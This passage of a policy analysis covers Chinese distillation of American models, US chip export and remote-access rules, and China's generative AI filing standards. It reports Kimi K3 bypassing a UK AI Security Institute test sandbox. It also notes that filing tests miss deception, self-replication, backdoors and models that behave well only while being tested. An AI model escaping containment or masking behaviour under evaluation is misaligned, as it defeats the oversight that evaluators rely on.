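How much Chinese developers depend on copying is unknown, and the evidence is mixed. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, so it evidently valued the newest outputs. But Lambert considers the Chinese developers' own reinforcement learning systems excellent. A government that assumed they depended entirely on copying would risk losing more of its lead than it expected.

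The effect of a delay also depends on what it restricts. During a one-month review before release, copiers can't use the new model, but its developer can keep using it for research if the rule allows that. Such a review doesn't reduce the developer's lead over a follower that depends on copying, and might even extend it.

### Sanctions and restricted release

The United States has done little to punish copying. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October 2026, it had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation. Exporters need a licence to supply the foreign companies on that list. Zhipu has been on it since January 2025, but for helping to modernise China's military. *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department rule of 16 November restricts Chinese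 companies' remote access to advanced chips. However, copying a model's answers does not require access to the chips it runs on.

The Just Security article proposes escalating in stages, from putting the companies on the Entity List to barring them from American cloud services and finally freezing their assets. It acknowledges that listed Chinese companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks, and that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. Beijing has already threatened countermeasures if Washington constrains Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). Criminal charges would be hard to enforce against people in China, and it is unclear whether a model's answers count as trade secrets.

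American developers can also restrict what they release. Anthropic now shows summaries of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text and limits what new customers can do with earlier parts of a conversation. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that these and other measures had cut the data that copiers collected by 90 to 99 per cent. The reduction was much larger than sceptics expected. In July, Uren (2026) had doubted in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that the United States could stop distillation, and Lambert thought it almost impossible to prevent completely. But the measurement covers only Anthropic's models. A copier can still turn to another American company or buy recorded conversations, which Martindale describes as harder to stop.

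The measures also cost Anthropic "meaningful revenue", according to Xu, because the company turned away copiers who would have paid for trillions of tokens. At $10 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $10 million. Some honest customers had to rewrite their software, and the filters wrongly block under 0.1 per cent of requests.

A stricter policy would keep the best models inside a developer's own apps, so that other companies couldn't build products on them. Suppose a model earns $2 billion evenly over a year, 40 per cent of it from companies that build on it. Withholding the model from those companies for the first three months would cost the developer $200 million, two-thirds of the $300 million that the 30 per cent oversight requirement would add to a $1 billion training run. Some customers might switch to Chinese models, which are cheap and easy to adopt, instead of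 waiting. Lambert expects no leading developer to stop selling model access to other companies soon.

If only one developer restricts access, copiers move to its competitors, which then earn the revenue it turned away. A national mandate could require every American frontier developer to protect its models' outputs to the same standard. No developer would then lose customers to an American rival with weaker protections, and foreign developers that depend on American models would have fewer of them to copy.

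## Chips and cloud computing as leverage over foreign developers

A foreign developer that copies American models still needs advanced chips to train its own. Nearly all the best chips depend on American technology, so the United States can influence who uses them. It has mostly used this power to keep chips away from China. It could instead let Chinese developers use the chips on condition that they supervise training as an American mandate would require. The mandate would then put American developers at less of a disadvantage, because some of their main rivals would bear a similar burden.

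### Why American law covers chips made in Taiwan

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. Nvidia, in California, designs most of those used outside China, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest circuits with machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and American and Japanese companies supply much of the other manufacturing equipment. South Korean companies supply most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

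American export law covers most of this chain through the foreign direct product rule. A product made abroad falls under American jurisdiction if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment, even if it contains no American parts. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some of these, so a chip that travels from Taiwan through Singapore to a data centre in Malaysia can need an American licence without ever entering the United States. Foreign companies have a strong reason to comply because Washington can cut them off from American technology.

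Until recently this power covered the chips but not the computing done on them. In 2009 the Commerce Department advised that supplying computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Through this kind of remote access, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced Nvidia chip could legally rent time on one in Malaysia.

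### From the 2022 controls to licensed H200 sales

The current controls date from October 2022, when Commerce began requiring licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. It tightened them a year later (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Since November 2023, sellers have also needed a licence to supply buyers outside China whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, 2026).

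In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended export licensing worldwide. The chip industry objected strongly, and in *SIA Comments on IFR* (2025) the Semiconductor Industry Association criticized country-by-country quotas on "a vast array of mainstream computing products". Allied governments also protested. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

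The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed one of the controls on chip sales to China. Officials now consider applications to sell China Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, whereas previously they would normally have refused them. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The number of each chip sold to China can't exceed half the number sold to American customers.

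Washington then cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. If they all bought the maximum, they would get more computing power than Huawei had sold in Ascend 910C chips by March 2026. But very few had arrived by July, and Chinese customs was still blocking them in September, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

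### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts remote access to computing power by regulating the chips that provide it. The Commerce Department released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies from China or other countries under American arms embargoes. An operator that takes on such customers after receiving its chips also needs a licence.

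"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed adjusted for arithmetic precision. An Nvidia H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At 30 per cent of their top speed, that many chips would need about 14 years to do the 10²⁶ calculations of a large frontier training run. The rule therefore covers far more than frontier training. Morrison Foerster note that data centres count together if they are networked to share work, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by splitting a cluster.

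Officials review each application on its merits, so the rule is not a ban. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". As recently as May, the bureau had told bona fide operators that they could keep using their chips until further notice, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

The rule leaves two gaps. First, it exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shoppers and social media users see. The chips that run them can also train language models, so a regulator would have to know how a customer uses them. Second, the rule apparently doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, because it works through exports and transfers abroad.

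Commerce also threatened import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. Unusually, it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). Four days later the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that remote access "has been curtailed" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, that Chinese companies had ordered few, and that China was probably "many years behind" on chips. He called American laboratories' technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

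Congress may go further. The House has passed a bill that would bring remote access under export law (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). On 3 December, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. None of the three had become law by 4 December.

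The Chip Security Act, which senators were considering for the same package in November, would require companies to verify where advanced chips are, whether through inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called these requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment. A location check would help catch smuggling but can't show who is using a chip or what for.

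### Megaspeed as a test of enforcement

The November rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplied Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia.

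The Department of Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, according to its joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singaporean police jointly inspected the company. The Justice Department then took over, and Commerce paused its inquiry at Justice's request. No charges against either company had been reported by 11 November 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request*, 2026). Singapore's police found no offence, although investigations continue (The Straits Times, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026). Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December that he had been unaware of any diversion (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The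 strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

The diversion is still an allegation, so it isn't clear how many chips reached China. But the case shows that enforcement can take longer than a frontier training run. At least five months passed between the start of the investigation and the inspection, and a training run can be over in three. Even a small diversion could matter. If a tenth of $12 billion worth of chips had been diverted, at an assumed $40,000 each, that would be 30,000 chips. If they were as fast as H100s, they could do 10²⁶ calculations in a little over four months.

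Enforcement also depends on politics. Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. A government that hesitates to act on suspected smuggling during a trade truce might also hesitate to stop a Chinese company's training run over a missing safety report.

The record in other cases is better. The Commerce and Justice departments say prosecutors have charged 17 people in six other investigations into smuggling worth billions of dollars. But those cases concern the movement of chips, and officials have much less experience checking how customers use chips that arrived legally.

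### Denying compute and granting it on conditions

The US government can use its control over chips to slow Chinese developers by denying them access, or it can let foreign developers use the chips if they meet oversight requirements. Denial protects an American lead, which could give the United States time for oversight at home. Conditional access would extend oversight to developers abroad.

The likely effect of denial is modest. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that computing power rented abroad makes up 23 per cent of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32 per cent in 2027. If Chinese developers lost that 23 per cent, the effect would be the same as needing 30 per cent more compute. At American rates of progress, they would fall behind by one to two months, about as long as the hypothetical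 mandate's compute requirement would delay American developers.

If the government enforced the November rule perfectly and refused every licence, it could roughly cancel the competitive effect of that requirement, though not of the one-month review. The actual delay for Chinese developers could be longer if, as Garcia Herrero expects, China mainly loses training capacity, or shorter if they moved their other work onto Chinese chips and kept their best chips for training.

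Denying Chinese developers chips and cloud computing would not make any of their models safer, however. A developer that loses a quarter of its compute has more reason to cut back on oversight.

### How conditional access would work

Imagine that a Chinese developer wants to rent 50,000 chips with the speed of H100s in a Malaysian data centre for 90 days. At 30 per cent of their top speed, that is enough for about 1.15 × 10²⁶ calculations. A licence with an oversight condition could work like this:

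1. **Customer identification.** The data centre's operator finds out who the customer is and who ultimately owns it, and tells the American regulator. The November rule already requires operators to check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership.
2. **A compute threshold.** The oversight duty starts when a training run passes a set size. A limit on the number of chips would also cover companies that only run chatbots, so this threshold should count calculations. At 10²⁵, the developer in the example would cross it after about eight days.
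3. **A declared training plan.** Before starting, the developer states how many chips it will use, for how long, and for which stages of training. To meet the 30 per cent requirement, it must set aside 30 of every 130 units for oversight, or about a million of its 4.5 million chip-days.
4. **Proof of compliance.** The operator reports how much computing the customer used. The developer keeps training logs and saved copies of the model. Inspectors pick a few stretches of the run at random, repeat them on other chips and check that they get the same result.
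5. **Cut-off.** If the records don't match the plan, the operator suspends the customer. An operator that fails to do so gets no more chips.

The last step may come too late, because a developer cut off after 60 days has already done two-thirds of the training and could finish elsewhere. The licence would therefore have to require that the model's weights stay in the data centre until the final inspection. Even then, a single careless or dishonest operator could let someone steal a copy.

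This leverage works through the data centre's operator. An American regulator can't send police into a Malaysian data centre, but it can block the operator's next shipment of chips. The threat is strong while the operator is growing and needs new chips every year, and would be much weaker if the operator were content with the chips it had.

### Precedents for access with conditions

The United States has often attached conditions to chip exports, but these have concerned theft, resale and military use. In 2024 it created a scheme that let pre-approved foreign data centres receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, the data centres had to meet high standards of physical security and cybersecurity, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*.

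The Diffusion Rule came closer to conditional access for training. It aimed to give large clusters to buyers "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations", in the words of Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. For some sales to companies in allied countries, the buyer had to promise not to transfer the chips, or rent out access to them, outside those countries. For orders larger than about 16,000 H100s, Commerce had to receive that promise before the chips were shipped, according to Hogan Lovells. Commerce never enforced the rule, so nobody knows how well buyers would have kept these promises.

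The H200 rule has the most detailed conditions now in force. The Chinese buyer must check its customers and keep out unauthorised remote users. The seller must list any remote users from eight countries, including China and Russia. An independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips before export. These conditions cover customer identification, the first step of the Malaysian example, quite well.

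None of the three schemes required buyers to train their models safely. Requiring this of Chinese developers would be new, and it would hold them to a stricter standard than American developers now face. The United States would have to impose a training mandate on its own developers first, or Beijing could dismiss the condition as a pretext.

Under the H200 rule, officials consider sales of these chips to buyers in China case by case, but still normally refuse sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. The opposite would make more sense for anyone hoping to build a system of conditional access on the rule, because inspectors could visit a data centre in Malaysia much more easily than one in Inner Mongolia.

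### Whether Chinese developers would accept

The offer must be worth more to a developer than what it loses to oversight. This is easy to achieve if the condition covers only training on rented chips. If a developer rents 40 units of compute and oversight adds 30 per cent to the compute its work needs, it can still do about 31 units of other work, compared with none without the licence.

But the developer could easily avoid such a narrow condition. Much of the supervision happens in post-training, and the developer could pretrain a model on rented Nvidia chips, then post-train it at home on Huawei chips, where inspectors in Malaysia would not see the work.

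The condition would therefore have to cover all the developer's frontier training, including the part in China, which makes the bargain much harder. In the table, a hypothetical developer has 100 units of compute, some of them rented abroad. It loses the rented units if it refuses the condition, but if it accepts, it has to meet the 30 per cent requirement on all 100.

| Share rented abroad | Compute for other work if it refuses | Compute for other work if it accepts | Largest requirement worth accepting |
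|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 77 | 11% |
| 23% | 77 | 77 | 30% |
| 32% | 68 | 77 | 47% |
| 50% | 50 | 77 | 100% |

The last column comes from a simple formula:

largest requirement = share rented ÷ (1 − share rented)

At the estimated national average of 23 per cent, a Chinese developer would be almost indifferent to the 30 per cent requirement. Any further drawback, such as a one-month review or the risk of revealing secrets to American inspectors, would tip it towards refusing. If the share rises to 32 per cent, accepting becomes clearly better. Companies also differ widely from the average. ByteDance, the dominant customer of Southeast Asia's two biggest China-linked data-centre operators, probably has much more to lose than a developer that trains mostly in China.

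The United States therefore has enough leverage to get foreign developers to accept light conditions, and perhaps to get some companies to accept costly ones, but not enough to impose a doubling of compute on Chinese developers in general.

### What weakens the leverage

Chinese chips are the most important limit on this leverage. Garcia Herrero puts the performance of Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 at 55 to 75 per cent below the H100's, so a developer would need roughly two to four of them to replace one H100. China can compensate by using more chips, but its main chipmaker, SMIC, has limited capacity, which AI companies have to share with makers of phone and car chips. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own designs manufactured abroad.

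China is therefore far from self-sufficient, but its blocking of the H200s suggests that its government is willing to accept a shortage now to become independent later. Since it turned away chips that came with few conditions, it is unlikely to welcome chips that come with foreign inspectors. Rented computing may be different, because fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion towards a single ByteDance loan, reportedly for data centres in Southeast Asia.

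Inspection is also difficult. To find out what a developer is using the chips for, inspectors need to see its code, data and logs, which are its most valuable secrets. A Chinese company might show them to an inspector from Malaysia or Singapore, but is unlikely to show them to one from the American government.

The countries that host the data centres have a financial stake in US licensing decisions. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 per cent of live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China, and that the share of total capacity could be as high as 63 per cent. Data centres in the region have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans since 2023, and the largest known lenders are the region's own banks. If Washington refuses licences, these countries lose tenants and their banks may lose money. They would have good reason to prefer conditional access, which would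 let the tenants stay, and perhaps to help with inspections. Singapore's part in the Megaspeed inspection shows that they can cooperate in this way.

If Dutch and Japanese companies sold China better chipmaking equipment, Chinese factories could catch up sooner and the American offer would be worth less. One Senate proposal would compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions. This may work, but allied protests against the Diffusion Rule suggest that it would damage the goodwill a joint oversight scheme would need.

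China could also retaliate by withholding rare earths, and its trade truce with the United States ends on 10 January 2027. A threat to cut off a Chinese developer is less credible if American factories would then run short of rare-earth magnets.

Finally, conditional access requires some denial, because no developer will accept an oversight requirement if it can get the same chips without one. But denial also weakens conditional access over time, because the longer Chinese developers go without foreign chips, the more they invest in their own. If denial cut the rented share from 23 to 10 per cent, the largest requirement worth accepting would fall from 30 to 11 per cent. A government that wants to bargain with chips therefore has to make the offer while Chinese developers still need them. The AI Overwatch Act would also narrow the offer, since for at least 18 months no president could sell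 China Blackwell chips in return for safer training.

### Evidence that conditions can bind

The first evidence should come soon after 17 February 2027, when existing data centres need their licences. If Commerce refuses nearly every application involving Chinese customers, the rule is simply a way to deny them access. If it grants some with conditions, those conditions will show whether it cares only about who the customer is or also about what the customer trains.

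Market data can help show whether the rule has any effect. Garcia Herrero suggests watching the price of renting chips, Malaysia's imports of servers and the number of cancelled leases. If Chinese tenants stay without licences and their landlords go unpunished, no condition is likely to constrain them. If they leave and their next models still arrive on time, they needed the chips less than US officials thought.

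Inspection could be tested without China. An American developer could train a mid-sized model in a foreign data centre under the proposed rules and secretly break its declared plan, for example by using half of the oversight compute to improve the model's coding. Inspectors who hadn't been told what to look for would have to find the breach from the records and get the run stopped before it finished. If they failed even though the developer was cooperating with the test, they would have little chance of catching an uncooperative developer.

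## China's own requirements on how models are trained

Beijing doesn't need American chips to impose conditions on Chinese developers. Since 2023 it has required companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to follow rules on training data, labelling and testing, so Chinese developers do face regulatory costs in training. But these costs look small beside those of the hypothetical mandate, and the rules mainly govern what a model tells the public. They do very little to detect a model that deceives its developers or escapes their control.

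### The 2023 Interim Measures

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through an API, which lets other companies' software use the model.

China requires providers to train models using data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They must also take effective steps to make the data more accurate, objective and diverse. When people label data, the provider must write clear labelling rules, train the labellers and spot-check their work. If a model produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, correct the model through further training and report the problem.

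Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Officials can demand an explanation of where the training data came from, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works. They can suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation.

The Measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A Chinese developer that keeps its best model in its laboratory therefore has none of these duties for that model. The exemption also covers a model sold only abroad. The EU's AI Act similarly excludes models before they reach the market.

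China has recently begun to supervise some AI exports, but for a different purpose. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that developers have had to register certain technology transfers since 16 October 2026, and that a draft list would add 23 AI technologies to the country's export controls. The draft controls would not cover foreign customers who use a Chinese model through a website, app or API. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered to release models openly and license them overseas.

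### The standard behind the filing

The Measures don't define how clean training data must be or how many bad answers a model may give. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set those limits in February 2024 in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). The document also told developers what to test and what to include in the assessment report they submit when filing. A developer could do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it did its own, its legal representative and the people in charge of the safety and legal assessments had to sign the report.

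A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, incorporated most of this text on 1 November 2025. The prefix GB/T means that the standard is recommended rather than mandatory. But the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which contains the standard, describes it as support for filing, testing and evaluation, so a developer that ignored it would have trouble showing that its service was ready.

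Both versions list 31 risks. Eight concern politics and public order, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or spreading pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

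Before collecting data from a source, the developer checks a sample and must reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which in practice means any of the first 29 risks. It checks again after collection, then filters all the data before training. During training, it must treat the safety of the model's answers as one of the main measures of quality. A second person has to approve every example that the developer labels for safety training.

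The developer also prepares a library of at least 10,000 banned or suspicious keywords and three question banks. The first bank has at least 2,000 questions that might draw out any of the 31 risks. The second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the third has at least 500 that it should answer. The developer is expected to update the keywords weekly and the first two banks monthly.

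### Preparing a model for filing

Suppose a developer has trained a text model on 100 million documents and wants to offer it as a public chatbot. The standard's minimum samples and pass marks would give these results:

| Check | Sample | Pass mark | Result the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read training data | 4,000 documents | 96% clean | No more than 160 bad documents |
| Software scans training data | 10 million documents (10%) | 98% clean | No more than 200,000 bad documents |
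| People judge answers | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | No more than 100 bad answers |
| Software judges answers | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | No more than 100 bad answers |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | At least 285 refusals |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | No more than 15 refusals |

If the model refuses only 270 of the 300 questions in the fifth row, it fails. The developer might then train it on more examples of refusals and test it again. If that training also made the model refuse 20 of the harmless questions, it would fail the last check instead, so the developer has to balance the two requirements.

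The staff time is modest. Reading the sample would take 133 hours at two minutes per document, judging 1,600 answers would take 80 hours at three minutes each, and writing 3,000 test questions would take 500 hours at ten minutes each. If the developer also has 50,000 safety examples and the second person spends a minute on each, that adds 833 hours. The total is about 1,550 hours, or a month's work for ten people. At $50 an hour, that is less than $80,000, while a frontier system costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

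*Deep Ignorance* puts the computing power needed to filter the whole dataset at less than 1 per cent of training compute. Filtering would delay a developer with fixed compute by about two days at most, compared with 1.8 months for the 30 per cent requirement.

These estimates leave out legal advice, licences for copyrighted material and writing the safety examples. They also assume that regulators don't enforce the rule on personal information literally. Under GB/T 45654, an assessor samples at least 4,000 items from all the training data, and if any of them contains personal information, the developer must show consent or another legal basis. A developer that had copied a large part of the web could hardly ask everyone mentioned in it for consent. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, doubts that China can enforce its stricter provisions, given the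 fierce competition and how quickly companies update their models.

### How much filing slows launches

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing, 133 of them in the previous two months, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The total had been just over 700 at the end of 2025. Another 955 applications had only registered with local offices, because they use a model that someone else has already filed. Most of the testing therefore falls on the companies that supply models, and thousands of small businesses can build on those models without repeating the tests.

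The regulator's notice counts completed filings but doesn't give waiting times or the number of applicants who failed or gave up. The count shows that the process handles about two services a day, but that rate is possible even if each approval takes six months.

Baidu's Ernie Bot is the clearest case of a delay. It waited about six months for its security assessment, but that was in 2023, when the procedure was new. Apple has gone through the procedure too. Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) links to a 9 November headline reporting that Apple Intelligence had completed a filing to add tablets and laptops. Apple evidently accepted a check before release in China while it was withholding its new assistant from European iPhones, though the headline doesn't include the length of the check.

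A company could lose many Chinese customers if the wait is long, but its researchers can use the finished model in the meantime. The Measures also allow the company to sell the model abroad before the Chinese service is ready.

### How political rules change a model's answers

The minimum sizes of the question banks show that the rules are mostly for controlling risks concerning politics, public order and discrimination. The main bank must have at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in this group, but only 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, of which 850, or three-quarters, are about the first group. The developer can choose the subjects of the remaining 870 questions in the 2,000-question bank.

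To pass, a developer has to teach its model acceptable answers about Chinese politics as well as refusals. The questions that the model should answer include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those sampled. Teaching it these answers takes suitable training data, which may be why DeepSeek, by Anthropic's account, asked Claude for replies that censors would accept.

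Comparing a Chinese model's answers with an American model's cannot isolate the effect of these rules, because the models also differ in their training data and their developers' other choices. A better experiment would give two copies of one pretrained model the same ordinary post-training, but also train one of them on data designed to help it pass the filing tests. Researchers would ask both copies the same questions about Chinese history, in Chinese and English, and historians would mark errors and omissions without knowing which copy wrote each answer. Coding and maths tests would show whether the extra training had reduced the model's general ability.

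Many Chinese models are open-weight, so researchers could also compare a company's public chatbot with a downloaded copy of the same model. If the chatbot refused a question that the downloaded copy answered, a filter or hidden instruction was probably responsible. If both refused, the developer had probably trained the refusal into the model, and foreign businesses that build on the model would inherit it.

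These experiments should also test honesty on other subjects. A model that has to give an approved answer when its training data support a different one might learn to conceal information on other subjects too. If this conjecture is right, China's political rules would make models harder to oversee.

### Why competitive developers accept the rules

China's experience is good evidence against the broadest version of the competition argument, that any duty on training will ruin a country's developers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the American frontier under China's training rules. Nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without the rules, but the rules have clearly not kept Chinese developers from competing.

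Model developers, including Alibaba's cloud division, Baidu, MiniMax and DeepSeek, also helped draft GB/T 45654. Their involvement may explain why the tests are practical to run, and perhaps why they are not very demanding.

China's rules also protect developers that comply, and pay for testing, from losing customers at home to rivals that don't. The CAC can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the Measures. TC260-003 required companies building a public service on someone else's foundation model to use one that its developer had filed. A United States mandate would offer comparable protection only if it covered models sold in the country as well as those trained there.

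The evidence doesn't show that developers would accept heavier requirements. A developer that accepts a month of work by ten people and about 1 per cent more compute might still fight a rule that required 30 per cent more compute. The Measures also don't cover models that a developer keeps in its laboratory, so they leave out much of the work that a training oversight mandate would supervise.

### What the tests miss

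The 31 risks do not include a model deceiving its developers, evading a shutdown or copying itself to another computer. In August 2026 Kimi K3 bypassed the isolated environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A model could pass every check in the filing example and still bypass such an environment.

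The tests are also poorly suited to rare, severe failures. If a model behaves dangerously once in every 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 questions has less than a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. Even if the behaviour appeared, the model would still pass, because the test allows up to 100 bad answers. That allowance may be reasonable for offensive remarks, but not for attempts to escape human control. A model that recognised the test could also behave well until the test ended.

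TC260-003 contained one sentence on this danger. It told developers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, replicate itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to AI's possible use in making malware or biological and chemical weapons. The document set no test or pass mark for these risks, and GB/T 45654 dropped the sentence.

The newer standard requires developers to check their models regularly for backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger switches on) and to keep records of the results. This is the closest China's filing tests come to checking for concealed misbehaviour. But in September 2026 Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that China still lacked routine professional testing for poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of safety guardrails, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*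 (2026).

### Frontier risk in law and in guidance

China's official guidance covers frontier risk in much more detail than its binding rules do. TC260 published three versions of an AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's direction, one each September from 2024 to 2026. The first warned that future AI might acquire outside resources, replicate itself and compete with people for control. The second added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 released the third on 14 September 2026, with updated risk categories and countermeasures. According to *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* (Carr, 2026), this version covers highly autonomous systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. It proposes remedies including continual safety evaluations and ways to intervene in an emergency.

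Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the framework's first version a governance "toolbox" rather than new hard law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise interpreted the second version as an attempt to improve frontier safety without heavy-handed regulation.

| Document | Legal force | Provisions on deception or loss of control |
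|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Binding regulation | None |
| TC260-003 (2024) | Technical basis for filing | A call for caution, with no test |
| Safety Governance Frameworks (2024–2026) | Guidance | Evaluations, human control, emergency intervention |
| GB/T 45654 (in effect from November 2025) | Recommended standard that supports filing | Backdoor checks, but no test for deception |
| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | Government guidelines | Detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour |
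| Broader AI law | Not yet enacted | Undecided |

The guidelines on agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) list "operational loss of control" as a risk and direct developers to let users make the final decisions. They are more specific than the frameworks, but they cover how agents behave in use, not how much oversight a developer should apply during training.

Carr argues that China's assessments and filings already do some of what Amodei wants evaluators inside AI companies to do. This is a fair point about accountability, since Chinese executives have had to sign safety reports and officials can demand explanations of how a company trained its model. But an evaluator inside the laboratory could watch training and examine a model before release, while a Chinese regulator may see only the developer's own report and a finished service. The Straits Times notes that China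 hasn't proposed embedded monitors, although its standards allow outside assessments.

China may later adopt binding rules on frontier risk. Sun Xiaobo, a Foreign Ministry official, said in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes planned standards that would apply from development to use, with no published timetable.

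It is less clear how high loss of control would rank in China's requirements. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led safety benchmark for large models that was meant to address concerns such as data leaks and false answers. If Beijing decided to test for deception, it could add the tests to the standard that developers already use for filing. It would also have to close the exemption for models that never reach the Chinese public, because a dangerous model could do harm before anyone filed it.

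## Whether Chinese developers and the Chinese government would match Western safety costs

Chinese developers could match American oversight without a new Chinese law, either by choice or because Beijing agreed to it in talks with Washington. So far they have made many of the same promises as American developers but published less about how they keep them. American testers have mostly found their models' safeguards weaker. The two governments are talking about AI risks, but neither has accepted a duty that would slow its developers.

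### Promises and disclosures

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set limits on the risks they would accept, to publish those limits by February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model that they couldn't keep within them. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16. METR's December 2025 version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies, none of them Chinese.

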